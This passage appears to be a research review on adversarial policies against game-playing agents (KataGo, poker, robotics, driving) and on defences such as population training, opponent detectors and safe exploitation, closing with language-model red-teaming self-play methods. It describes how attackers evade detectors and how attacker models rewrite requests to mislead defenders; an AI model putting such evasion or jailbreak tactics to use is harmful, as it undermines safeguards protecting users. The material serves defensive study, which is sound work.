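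In an invented example, each round of training teaches the victim to handle 10% of the attacks that still beat it. Eliminating 99% of the original attacks would then take 44 rounds and about 26,000 GPU-days, more than it took to train the June 2022 KataGo. If each round eliminated only 1% of the remaining attacks, it would take 459 rounds and about 275,000 GPU-days. Even then, an adversary would need to find only one of the remaining attacks.

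### What eighty opponents buy

Training against a population has a similar problem, because $n$ opponents multiply the total training by $n+1$. In the Laser Tag experiments from *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, using 80 opponents raised the total from 25 million timesteps to $81 \times 25 = 2{,}025$ million.

Giving the defender 81 times as much training roughly doubled the number of timesteps the attacker needed to succeed, from just under 15 million. As a share of the defender's total training, that number fell from nearly 60% to about 1.5%.

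Czempin and Gleave still consider the extra compute acceptable in many cases. Developers often have far more computing power than attackers, and they can train the opponents in parallel. More self-play usually helps little once an agent has stopped improving, so training against a population is at least a useful way to use spare computing power. Some games also need very few opponents. In Simple Push, two were enough, which only tripled the compute required.

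### How many strategies a game can require

Covering a strategy space could in principle take an enormous number of opponents. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives the example of a guessing game in which one player writes a string of $k$ zeros and ones, and the other wins only by guessing every digit. The number of states grows in proportion to $k$, but the writer's equilibrium strategy is to choose each of the $2^k$ strings with equal probability, and with 20 digits there are over a million strings. Double oracle, which adds best responses to a population one round at a time, has to find all of these strings to reach an exact equilibrium.

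The writer can be nearly safe with far fewer strings. If it picks one of 100 at random with equal probability, even the best guesser wins only 1% of games. Covering most of a strategy space can therefore take little compute, even when covering all of it takes a lot.

Zhang and Sandholm also construct a game where approximate safety takes a lot of compute. Each player picks a number, and the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players always pick the highest number available, so a population needs only one strategy. But double oracle never adds a number more than one above the highest it already has. For example, if both players' populations contain only the number 3, playing 4 wins two points and playing any higher number wins one, so double oracle adds 4.

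Suppose the players choose among $2^{20}$ numbers by making 20 binary choices. If double oracle starts from a random number for each player, it needs at least 350,000 rounds on average, even though the equilibrium uses very few strategies. A method that happened to try the highest number early would finish almost immediately.

These are worst cases, but Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong play, even in games with too many states to list. An agent that plays well can still be exploitable, though, as KataGo's losses show.

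Other versions of the algorithm have lower limits on the number of rounds they need. *XDO* (2021) combines actions from different strategies at each information state instead of choosing one whole strategy at the start of a game. It needs at most as many rounds as the game has information states, while the best known limit for PSRO grows exponentially with that number.

Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean less computation. According to *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), XDO halves its error target at each stage, and the work needed to meet the target grows as $4^j$, where $j$ is the stage number. Ten stages multiply the work by about a million. In the worst case, the total number of samples is again exponential in the number of information states.

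Zhang and colleagues showed in 2026 that choosing among many candidate responses can avoid some bad cases. In their example, if the equilibrium uses $S$ strategies, the expected number of additions approaches a limit of at most $2 + 2S$ as the number of candidates in each round grows without bound. But this count excludes the compute used to produce rejected candidates.

Equilibria in sampled versions of real games tend to use only a fraction of the available strategies. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) found this in all 15 of the sampled games it examined. That is encouraging for population training, but a table of sampled strategies can't include an attack that nobody has found.

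### Cycle size and population size

Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top whose width at each skill level represents how much cycling the game has there, and they link that width to the number of strategies a population needs. They prove that if a population contains an entire Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a better cluster. The population therefore has to cover all the styles at its current level, but it can drop those from lower levels.

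This suggests that training should take less compute as agents improve and the clusters shrink. Starting from a network that imitates human players, as AlphaStar did, may also save compute by skipping the widest levels. But developers can't measure the widest level without examining the whole game, and even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies.

The result for Go is much less encouraging if strategies fall into strict layers, because a cycle must then lie within a single layer. Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, so its widest layer must be at least that large. If training starts below that layer, Czarnecki and colleagues' guarantee requires a population of that size, which no computer could hold. The strategies in their proof are very weak, though, so practical training may never need to deal with most of them.

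Human chess data gives a far smaller number. Sanjaya and colleagues needed a population of about 50, which was close to the size of the largest Nash clusters. They warn that the two numbers need not match, because covering one cluster guarantees that the next strategy will be better, but not that the population will cover the next cluster. They grouped players by rating, and grouping by style could give a very different number.

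### Positions or strategies?

Czempin and Gleave ask whether the required population of opponents grows with the number of states or with the number of broad strategies. If it grows with the number of states, the method is unlikely to work in complex games, where each opponent also takes longer to train. They suspect that the number of broad strategies matters more.

Their experiments mildly support this, because Simple Push has a continuous range of positions but needed fewer opponents than Laser Tag, which takes place on a grid. But the games differ in other ways, and a little variety in the opponents' meaningless messages may have been enough to protect agents in Simple Push.

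Zhang and Sandholm's games show that the number of states can be a poor guide to how much compute is needed. The guessing game has few states, but exact safety requires a huge number of strategies. The number game also has few states, and one strategy is enough, but double oracle takes a very long time to find it.

Counting broad strategies may also greatly underestimate how many the population has to cover. Nearly all the attacks on KataGo are the same trick to a Go player, but a network may have to learn each variant as a new strategy. A network that learned the general idea would need fewer examples, so improving generalisation could save more computing power than enlarging the population.

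### Does the balance favour attackers?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go, because an attacker needs only one winning strategy and the defender has to prevent all of them. An attack also usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the victim.

Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends heavily on who adapts last. A defender can neutralise a known attack with little compute, in one case 8 GPU-days of training, while the next attack may take hundreds of GPU-days. If the developer keeps updating the program, attackers have to keep spending that larger amount. Once the developer freezes it, an attacker can take as long as necessary to find an attack and then use it repeatedly.

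Simple fixes can also increase the compute needed to find an exploit. Wang and colleagues' passing exploit took 20.4 GPU-days to find, which they estimated was 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After they added a rule against early passing, which required no training, the first checkpoint that could beat KataGo without search took 164 GPU-days, eight times as much.

Czempin and Gleave suggest limiting how often outsiders can play against an agent. A rough calculation for the May 2024 attack shows how effective this might be. The attack took 213 million training steps, and KataGo's software performs about a million steps per 250,000 new examples, which implies around 53 million examples. If each came from a different move and the victim answered one move per second, collecting them would take about 20 months. The adversary's search would also have to query the victim's network around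 300 times per move.

Limits on access can't protect a program that anyone can download, such as KataGo. They may not fully protect a closed one either, because an attacker can practise on a similar open program first. People have used the cyclic attack to beat FineArt, a closed Go program from the Chinese company Tencent.

More search during play increases the compute that both the attacker and the defender need. Tseng and colleagues found that quadrupling the victim's search slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train the atari adversary, mostly because each training game took longer. The defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game, whereas the attacker trains the adversary only once.

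How much extra search helps KataGo depends on the attack. Searching eight times as much stopped the atari adversary almost completely, but the original cyclic adversary still won most of its games when KataGo searched more than 2,400 times as much. The cyclic adversary didn't need to search more in response. Wang and colleagues found that it did best with 128 to 600 visits and that searching further might even hurt.

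In 2023, Wang and colleagues called for scaling laws, formulas that would predict how much adversarial training it takes to make the compute needed for an attack prohibitive. The later Go experiments can't provide one, because researchers stopped each attack at a different win rate and search level. However, they show no clear rise in the compute used for attacks. KataGo's total training compute nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, while the three successive adaptations of the cyclic attack took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days.

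Results from 2025 and 2026 don't establish how robustness grows with compute. The trend in the Core War experiments implied that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. In its much larger GPT-Red project, OpenAI produced more robust language models but didn't test them against a newly trained attacker. The Stratego program Ataraxos cost little to train, which suggests that better algorithms could make defence much cheaper, but its developers haven't yet reported how much an attack on it would cost.

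## Can an agent detect a hostile opponent and switch policies?

An agent can switch to a safer policy when its opponent looks hostile, but this helps only if the switch comes early enough and the safer policy is hard to beat. The best evidence comes from small poker games, where one program kept its expected losses within a set limit even against opponents that adapted to it. Nobody appears to have published a similar test in simulated robotics or Go, where an adversary could train against the detector and the safer policy together.

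### Detector, switching rule and fallback

The design has a detector, a switching rule and a fallback policy. The detector monitors the opponent's moves or the agent's own network and produces a score. The switching rule sets how high the score must be before the agent switches to the fallback policy, and whether it may switch back later.

In poker, an agent that detects a hostile opponent usually switches to an approximate equilibrium strategy. Other fallbacks include a policy that ignores the opponent, like the blinded runner in You Shall Not Pass, and a hard-coded rule. KataGo has such a rule to stop it from passing too early, though the rule is always on and needs no detector.

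The blinded runner gives a rough idea of what a switch could be worth. Ignoring draws, Gleave and colleagues' results give these win rates for the runner:

| Runner | Against the adversary | Against the normal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 14% | 53% |
| Blinded | 99% | 22% |

Suppose the runner starts each game sighted and goes blind when the detector fires. If that happens in a share $t$ of games against the adversary and a share $f$ of games against the normal opponent, the runner's win rates in per cent are

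$$14(1-t) + 99t = 14 + 85t, \qquad 53(1-f) + 22f = 53 - 31f$$

With a detector at $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the runner would win about 90% of games against the adversary and 51% against the normal opponent. The dual-trained runner, which practised against both opponents, won about 90% and 43%. A runner with a detector that caught 90% of adversarial games could match those results even with false alarms in a third of normal games.

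If a share $q$ of opponents are adversaries, switching raises the overall win rate when $85tq > 31f(1-q)$. With the rates above, this holds once adversaries make up 2% of opponents. If the detector fired at random, $t$ and $f$ would be equal, and switching would raise the win rate only if adversaries made up more than 27% of opponents.

This calculation favours the defence because it assumes that the adversary has trained only against the sighted runner and that the detector fires before the runner is in trouble. A real detector needs to observe some play first, and by then the runner may already be falling.

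### How well detectors work

Gleave and colleagues measured how unusual a victim's activations were. An agent could use this measure to detect a hostile opponent, but they didn't report detection or false-alarm rates. False alarms would probably be common in humanoid Sumo, where unfamiliar opponents produced unusual activations even when they were ordinary opponents.

Other detectors monitor the opponent. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a classifier on sequences of an agent's actions and rewards to label the agent as compliant or defective. The method assumes that defectors can be recognized because they break rules to earn more. An adversary in Go breaks no rules, so the classifier would need examples of adversarial play, and a new adversary might not resemble them. Liu and colleagues also point out that agents often can't see each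 other's actions or rewards.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) reports detection rates for hostile robots in a group that has to spread out over an area. The detector identified one type of hostile robot with a sensitivity of 88.3%, or 96.1% excluding robots that had failed to do any harm. For most types, the detection rate was fairly stable after 10 to 20 time steps. A "sneaky" robot took longest to catch because it waited before turning hostile.

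The danger from the cyclic attack on KataGo also isn't apparent until late in the game, so KataGo's estimate of its winning chances would be a poor detector. The adversary's terrible opening moves would be easier to spot, but beginners play terrible openings too. A false alarm against a beginner would do little harm if the fallback policy could still beat the beginner.

### Identifying an opponent from its play

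An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds. Suppose 1% of rock, paper, scissors players always throw rock and the rest choose at random. After $n$ rocks in a row, the probability that the opponent is a rock player is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/3^n}$$

which is 71% after five rocks and 99.8% after ten. The agent could then switch from random play to paper. But a hostile opponent could throw ten rocks as bait and change to scissors as soon as paper appears. The bait would cost it nothing on average, because every throw breaks even against random play.

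Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues used their 43 contest programs for rock, paper, scissors to test agents that adapt during a match. Several agents learned good counter-strategies and coped well with unfamiliar opponents, but they lost to the strongest contest programs.

*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) starts from a fixed set of opponent policies and prepares a response to each. The agent assumes the opponent is following one of these policies and keeps a running total of the errors in predicting its behaviour. When the errors show that the opponent has switched policies, the agent changes to its response for the most probable policy in the set. A newly trained adversary's policy wouldn't be in the set, but large errors for every known policy could still trigger a general-purpose fallback.

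*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector with such a fallback. The program normally adjusts its play to exploit the opponent. It also compares the distribution of the opponent's recent actions with that of the opponent's longer record, using a measure that is zero when the two match. If the difference passes a threshold, the program returns to a frozen policy close to equilibrium.

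They tested it in Leduc poker with four scripted changes in the opponent's style. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a real change a higher score than a false one (0.5 for guessing), ranged from 0.856 for gradual drift to 0.902 for a bait-and-switch opponent. After the bait-and-switch, the program needed 11.9 hands on average before it again earned more than the frozen policy would have, compared with 22.5 for an established search method. Removing the detector nearly tripled the program's loss against its worst opponent.

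These opponents changed at times fixed in advance, and none had trained to beat the program. Adapting also made the program somewhat easier to exploit, with a single-hand exploitability of 0.026, compared with 0.016 for the frozen policy. The 0.026 figure doesn't cover an opponent that manipulates the program over many hands.

### Restricted Nash responses

Exploiting an opponent is risky because the agent's model of it may be wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) accounts for this with a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may otherwise play however it likes. The agent's equilibrium policy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. Setting $p = 0$ gives an ordinary equilibrium, and $p = 1$ gives a best response to the model.

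If the model is that the opponent always throws rock, the responses are:

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Agent plays | Average win if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each option equally | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle response wins two-thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than this response does. Such a policy would also do better in the modified game, so the response would not have been part of an equilibrium there.

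Tests of the idea used two-player limit Texas hold'em, with models built from recorded hands. The table shows results, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for policies aimed at A60, a very weak program.

| Policy | Against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response | 582 | −45 | 78 |
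| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 0 (against itself) | 56 |

Johanson and colleagues then built a program that chose among four restricted Nash responses during a match, based on how well each was doing. It won more than the approximate equilibrium did against two programs it had no model of. A version that chose among best responses did poorly against the same two programs. Building each model typically required five million observed hands, so an agent would have to prepare its responses long before the match.

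### Risking only past gains

In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), an agent may risk only what it has already won above the game's value. Let $k_t$ be its allowance in round $t$, starting from zero. The agent must choose a policy $\pi_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. If the opponent then plays $b_t$, the new allowance is

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, b_t) - v$$

where $v$ is the game value and $u(\pi_t, b_t)$ is the policy's average result against that play. The policy can fall short of $v$ by no more than $k_t$, so the allowance never drops below zero. Over the whole match, the agent therefore averages at least the game value, whatever the opponent does.

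The formula uses average results because a lucky win doesn't mean the opponent made a mistake. An agent that risked winnings that came from luck could average less than the game value.

Under the rule, the agent can never leave the equilibrium in ordinary rock, paper, scissors. Random play breaks even against every strategy, so even an opponent that always throws rock adds nothing to the allowance. In the version with a well, where rock is a mistake, equilibrium play wins an average of a third of a point whenever the opponent throws rock. After three rocks, the agent could risk a full point by throwing paper. To bait the agent, an opponent would have to give up at least as much as it later won back.

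The rule needs an exact equilibrium to start from, which nobody has for the largest poker games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the approach to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard called adaptation safety, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the agent more exploitable.

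### Checking a policy before playing it

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let their program risk a fixed amount per hand from the start, but calculate the risk exactly. The program begins with an equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in different types of situation. It flags any action whose frequency is clearly more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of any false flag during a match is at most 5%.

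The program then builds a cautious model from the flagged actions and calculates restricted responses to it. Before using a response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount is over the limit (0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker). A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

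Li and Huang tested this against opponents that adapt. One opponent calculated an exact best response whenever the program changed its policy. The program's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, while a version without the limit lost an average of 1.79. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness, waited for the program to exploit it and then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit. In 36,000 test hands across three small games, no expected loss exceeded the calculated maximum by more than a tiny numerical error.

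The experiments also show that switching between whole policies can leave an agent exploitable. One alternative played a best response to its model of the opponent half the time and the equilibrium otherwise. It won about as much as Li and Huang's program against 24 scripted opponents, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the limit. An opponent that knows how to beat the best response can profit in every hand where the agent plays it.

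Detection was slow. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% needs around 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for each type of situation. Among 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, the program had found something to exploit in only one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

This program played the safe policy until it had evidence, so slow detection meant only that it won less than it could have. An agent that starts with a vulnerable policy and waits for signs of hostility could lose many games before it switches. In robotics and Go, however, nobody has a safe policy to start from.

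Nor can anyone calculate a best response in games that large. Hu and colleagues' program uses a looser limit that doesn't require one. It has a budget $B$ for how far its play may depart from the frozen policy during a session, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the session's winnings must lie between $-U$ and $U$, the program's average differs from the frozen policy's by at most

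$$U\sqrt{2B}$$

against the same opponent. A budget of 0.02, for example, limits the extra loss to $0.2U$, a fifth of the most it could lose in a session. The limit applies even to an opponent that has trained against the program, but it gives no protection against weaknesses in the frozen policy.

### Training against the switch

The main objection to a detector and a fallback is that together they form one fixed policy. If $h$ is everything the agent has seen so far, $D(h)$ the detector's score and $\tau$ the threshold, the agent plays

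$$\pi(a \mid h) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{main}}(a \mid h) & \text{if } D(h) < \tau \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(a \mid h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the developer freezes the detector and the policies, an attacker can train against the whole system as it would against any other victim. The attacker doesn't need to know about the detector, because if detection makes the adversary lose more often, ordinary training on wins and losses will steer it away from behaviour that triggers the detector.

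The adversary might learn to play normally until it is too late for the agent to switch. It might also find a way to beat the fallback policy, or trigger the switch on purpose and then play normally. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal opponent usually beats the blinded runner, so an adversary that triggered the switch this way might win almost as often as the original adversary did.

A Go program that detects a hostile opponent could switch to another program, such as Leela Zero. But Leela Zero also misjudges rings of stones, so an adversary trained against the pair could probably learn to beat both. If a developer had an unexploitable fallback, the agent could use it from the first move. The detector would then only help the agent win more against weak opponents.

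One way to prepare for such attackers is to train the detector against them. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020) does this for data theft, where an intruder tries to copy data out of a network unnoticed. The detector must keep false alarms under a strict limit while it trains against an attacker that responds to it. An attacker could steal data 50% faster against the best conventional anomaly detector than against this one. Even against this detector, the attacker's best option was still to steal some data.

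### Stealthier adversaries

Gleave and colleagues' adversaries made no effort to look normal, and Liu and colleagues note that a still image is enough to give them away. In Liu and colleagues' version of the attack, the attacker controls the opponent only part of the time. At each step, the opponent follows the adversarial policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$ and its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ otherwise:

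$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha$$

Let $\hat d$ and $d$ describe how often play visits each state without and with the attack, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert d - \hat d \rVert_1 \le \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side sums the differences over all states and ranges from 0 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is at most about 0.2. If a detector sees one randomly chosen state, its detection rate can then exceed its false-alarm rate by at most about 10 percentage points.

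The bound quickly becomes useless as the attacker gains control. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it exceeds 2 once $\epsilon$ is slightly above 1%, while Liu and colleagues' experiments used $\epsilon$ values of 20% and more. A detector can also watch a whole game instead of one state, which gives it more chances to notice anomalies.

In Robosumo, an attacker with 20% control won as often as one with full control but changed the states that the victim observed much less. Liu and colleagues measured this change but didn't run a detector, so their results don't show how many of these stealthier attacks a detector would catch.

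Holding back also made attacks weaker. The table shows the attacker's score, counting a draw as half a win, against victims trained to resist different amounts of control.

| Victim | Attacker has 30% control | 70% control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained against 30% control | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Trained against full control | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

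A detector might therefore be useful even if it rarely catches an attacker. If it forced attackers to limit themselves to 30% control, their score against the undefended victim would fall from 0.90 to 0.59. But an attacker with full control can choose when to misbehave, which may do more damage than misbehaving at random moments, at the same risk of detection.

### Defences that keep changing

The objection about fixed policies is weaker if the developer keeps updating the agent, because an attack may stop working before the attacker finishes training. But Tseng and colleagues beat KataGo's updated networks by adapting old adversaries, so updates help only if they come faster than attackers can adapt.

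An agent that updates itself automatically may still be predictable. Hu and colleagues' program and Li and Huang's both change their play between hands, but they do so by fixed rules, so an attacker could treat a whole match as one long game and learn which early moves lead the agent into a mistake later. Li and Huang's limit would still hold, because their program checks each policy against every possible opponent. An update rule without such a check could give an attacker a new way to exploit the agent.

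If attackers can't practise on a copy of the agent or a similar program, a developer could also run the agent on a private server, limit how often outsiders play against it, and look for signs of training across many games as well as hostility within a single one. An adversary may look harmless in any one game, but it usually needs millions of moves of practice, which would be hard to miss if they came from one account. An attacker could spread the practice over many accounts, but that would make the attack slower and more expensive.

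## Do the findings hold beyond two-player games?

Adversarial policies also work in games with several players and in games where the players' goals only partly conflict, and retraining has similar limits there. The theory is less useful in these games because an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its player a fixed result, and the safest policy may work badly with ordinary partners. In a simple driving simulation, though, training against 25 adversaries cut collisions with new adversaries by 90%. Researchers have also trained language models as attackers and defenders, but the main tests did not train a new attacker against the finished defender.

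### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

In a simple three-player game, each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a point. If all three always show heads, everyone breaks even, and a player who switched alone would lose two points, so always showing heads is an equilibrium policy. But if two players switch to tails together, the third loses two points in every game.

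Choosing at random is also an equilibrium policy, but it loses an average of one point per game to a pair who always match each other. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The game is still zero-sum, but a Nash equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing policy alone, and an attacker who controls two players can change both of their policies at once.

It also matters whether the players' goals conflict. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. A driver who always keeps left scores 1 with a partner who does the same and 0 against someone who wants a crash. Choosing a side at random guarantees an average of ½ against anybody, the best possible guarantee, but halves the driver's score with the partner who keeps left.

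Equilibria are also harder to find. *SUB-PLAY* notes that even approximating one in a multi-agent competition is at least as hard as the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

### Attacking a team without seeing all of it

The victims in *SUB-PLAY* are teams of two or three predators that chase faster prey around a flat area. The attacker controls the prey, which see only part of the game. Depending on the version, the prey see each predator with a certain probability, see only nearby predators, or can't see into a forest.

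The attack trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators and switches between these policies during play. Some numbers rarely come up. If the prey see each of $N$ predators with probability $\mu$, they see exactly $k$ of them with probability

$$\binom{N}{k}\, \mu^k (1-\mu)^{N-k}$$

With three predators and $\mu = 0.75$, the prey see all three 42% of the time, two 42% of the time, one 14% of the time, and no predators less than 2% of the time. The policies for rare cases would have too little experience to learn from, so the method shares experience between similar cases.

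This sharing made the attack much more effective. In one test with $\mu = 0.75$, the predators caught the prey in 90% of games when it followed a simple movement rule, 83% when it used separate policies without shared experience, 78% when it was an ordinary victim-play adversary, and 58% when it used the full attack. Training the adversaries took about 2.4% as long as training the victims.

The attack still worked when the prey couldn't see any predators. The prey had learned to run to the edge of the map at full speed and stay there, so the attack may have worked partly because this is a good way to flee, rather than because of a flaw in the predators. But predators that followed a simple rule caught these prey slightly more often than they caught the rule-following prey, so the tactic didn't work well against all predators.

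### Picking a policy at random from a pool

*SUB-PLAY* tested three defences. Five rounds of adversarial retraining did not stop the attack. Fine-tuning, in which the victims kept training while in use, had only a limited effect, probably because the new policies stayed close to the old ones. In the third defence, the victims picked policies at random from a pool they had prepared.

When the attacker could practise against the whole pool, the defence changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in all 30 settings. Choosing a policy at random helps only if no single strategy beats every policy in the pool, as in rock-paper-scissors, but here one adversary evidently could beat them all.

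The pool helped more when the attacker knew only a third of its policies, reducing the attack's effectiveness by about 13% on average and by 43% in the best case, although effectiveness rose in four of the 30 settings. If the victims picked each policy equally often and the attack had worked only against the policies the attacker knew, its effectiveness would have fallen by about two-thirds. The attack therefore kept most of its effectiveness against policies the attacker didn't know.

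The pool may have had too little variety, since the victims trained for each setting differed only in their random seeds. *SUB-PLAY* recommends making pools more varied and regularly replacing their policies, but doesn't test either.

### Harm from neutral agents

An attacker may not need to be the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, describes attacks through bystanders. In its StarCraft II tests, the victims fight small battles against the game's built-in program while the attacker controls neutral units that do them no direct harm. These units can influence the victims only through the shared surroundings, presumably by getting in their way or distracting them. The victims had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, so the presence of such units was not new to them.

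The attacker doesn't know the victims' rewards, so it can't simply train the neutral units to minimise them. It rewards signs of failure instead, such as damage to the victims or delays in their task. The neutral units often can't see these signs either, so a neural network estimates the reward at each step from what they can see. The network learns from finished games by reducing the error

$$\Bigl( R - \sum_t \hat r_t \Bigr)^2$$

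where $R$ depends on whether the victims failed and $\hat r_t$ is the estimated reward at step $t$.

The table shows how often the victims succeeded at each task, in per cent. The last two tasks come from a driving simulator.

| Task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100 | 4 |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100 | 10 |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95 | 8 |
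| Mixed armies of ten | 96 | 0 |
| Highway | 100 | 12 |
| Intersection | 72 | 28 |

As a defence, the victims retrained on one StarCraft map against three adversaries with frozen policies. Their win rate under attack rose from 0 to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%, so they had apparently specialised in the attacked version of the game. The paper doesn't mention mixing in ordinary games, which had largely prevented such losses in two-player retraining. It also doesn't report training a new adversary against the retrained victims.

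The paper argues that two-player defences don't carry over to such settings. PATROL, for example, covers only one victim and one opponent with opposite rewards. Neutral agents are extra players, and the defender may not know how many there will be. In the one-soldier battle, a victim trained with PATROL won 82% of games under attack. Its win rate dropped to 38% after the adversaries retrained against it, apparently in different numbers. With CAMP, a defence against tampering with an agent's observations, the victim won 6% of games in the same battle.

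The theoretical argument is sound, but the experiment is less conclusive because it doesn't separate the effect of training the adversaries more from the effect of changing how many there are.

### Driving against many adversaries

An earlier driving study had more success in a much simpler setting. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) hardened a program that follows another car along a simulated highway. The program had learned by imitating a driver that keeps two seconds behind the car in front. The adversary drives the front car and receives more reward as the gap shrinks. Limits on its speed and braking are meant to ensure that the follower can avoid every collision.

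A follower could stay safe by dropping far behind, so Kuutti and colleagues also penalised it for departing from its original behaviour. It learns to minimise

$$-L_A + \lambda\, \lvert a - a_0 \rvert$$

where $L_A$ is the adversary's training loss, $a$ is the follower's use of the pedals, and $a_0$ is what the original program would have done in the same situation. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Up to 50 adversaries learned separately, each in its own copy of the simulation, while the follower trained against all of them.

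Kuutti and colleagues then trained five new adversaries against each finished follower, for 2,500 drives each. The table shows the average number of collisions per adversary, along with the follower's average gap in ordinary driving.

| Follower trained against | Collisions with new adversaries | Gap in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 800 | 2.0 seconds |
| 1 frozen adversary, no penalty | 0 | 21.1 seconds |
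| 1 frozen adversary | 2,490 | 3.3 seconds |
| 1 learning adversary | 1,150 | 2.0 seconds |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 2.0 seconds |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 2.0 seconds |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 2.0 seconds |
| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 2.0 seconds |

Without the penalty, the follower never crashed but stayed an average of 585 metres behind, which is of little use on a highway. With the penalty and only one adversary, the follower became easier to exploit than the original program. Only training against several learning adversaries made it safer while keeping its normal driving almost unchanged. The result for 50 adversaries may be worse because Kuutti and colleagues kept the total at 2,500 training drives, so the follower got less practice against each one.

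The collision counts include drives from early in the new adversaries' training, so the finished adversaries probably caused collisions more often than the overall rate of 3%. The task also leaves little room for surprising strategies, since the follower observes only its speed, the difference in speed and the gap, and controls only the pedals. The highway and intersection attacks of 2025 involved several cars, and Kuutti and colleagues report no results for their defence in that kind of traffic.

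### Language models as attacker and defender

Some researchers treat safety training for language models as a game between two learned policies. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a request to mislead the defender, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten request. A classifier judges the answer, and the attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's. Half of the requests are harmless, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

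Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely, which scores −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0. Switching to that strategy would raise the defender's score, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

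The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the classifier accepts. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything, while the actual training penalises refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat the ban on such refusals as a limit on the allowed policies and argue that the theorem still applies. But that limit excludes the policy their proof uses, so their conclusion would hold only if some allowed policy were always safe.

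Letting both sides learn through self-play made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Self-play also made the defender more robust to PAIR, an attack in which another language model revises its prompt after each of the defender's replies. PAIR's success rate against a model with 14 billion parameters fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. However, PAIR doesn't train a new attacking policy.

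*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the contest between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. The paper's method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests or to deflect harmless ones. It also uses separate models for the two sides, because a model that can write harmful attacks may be unsafe as a defender.

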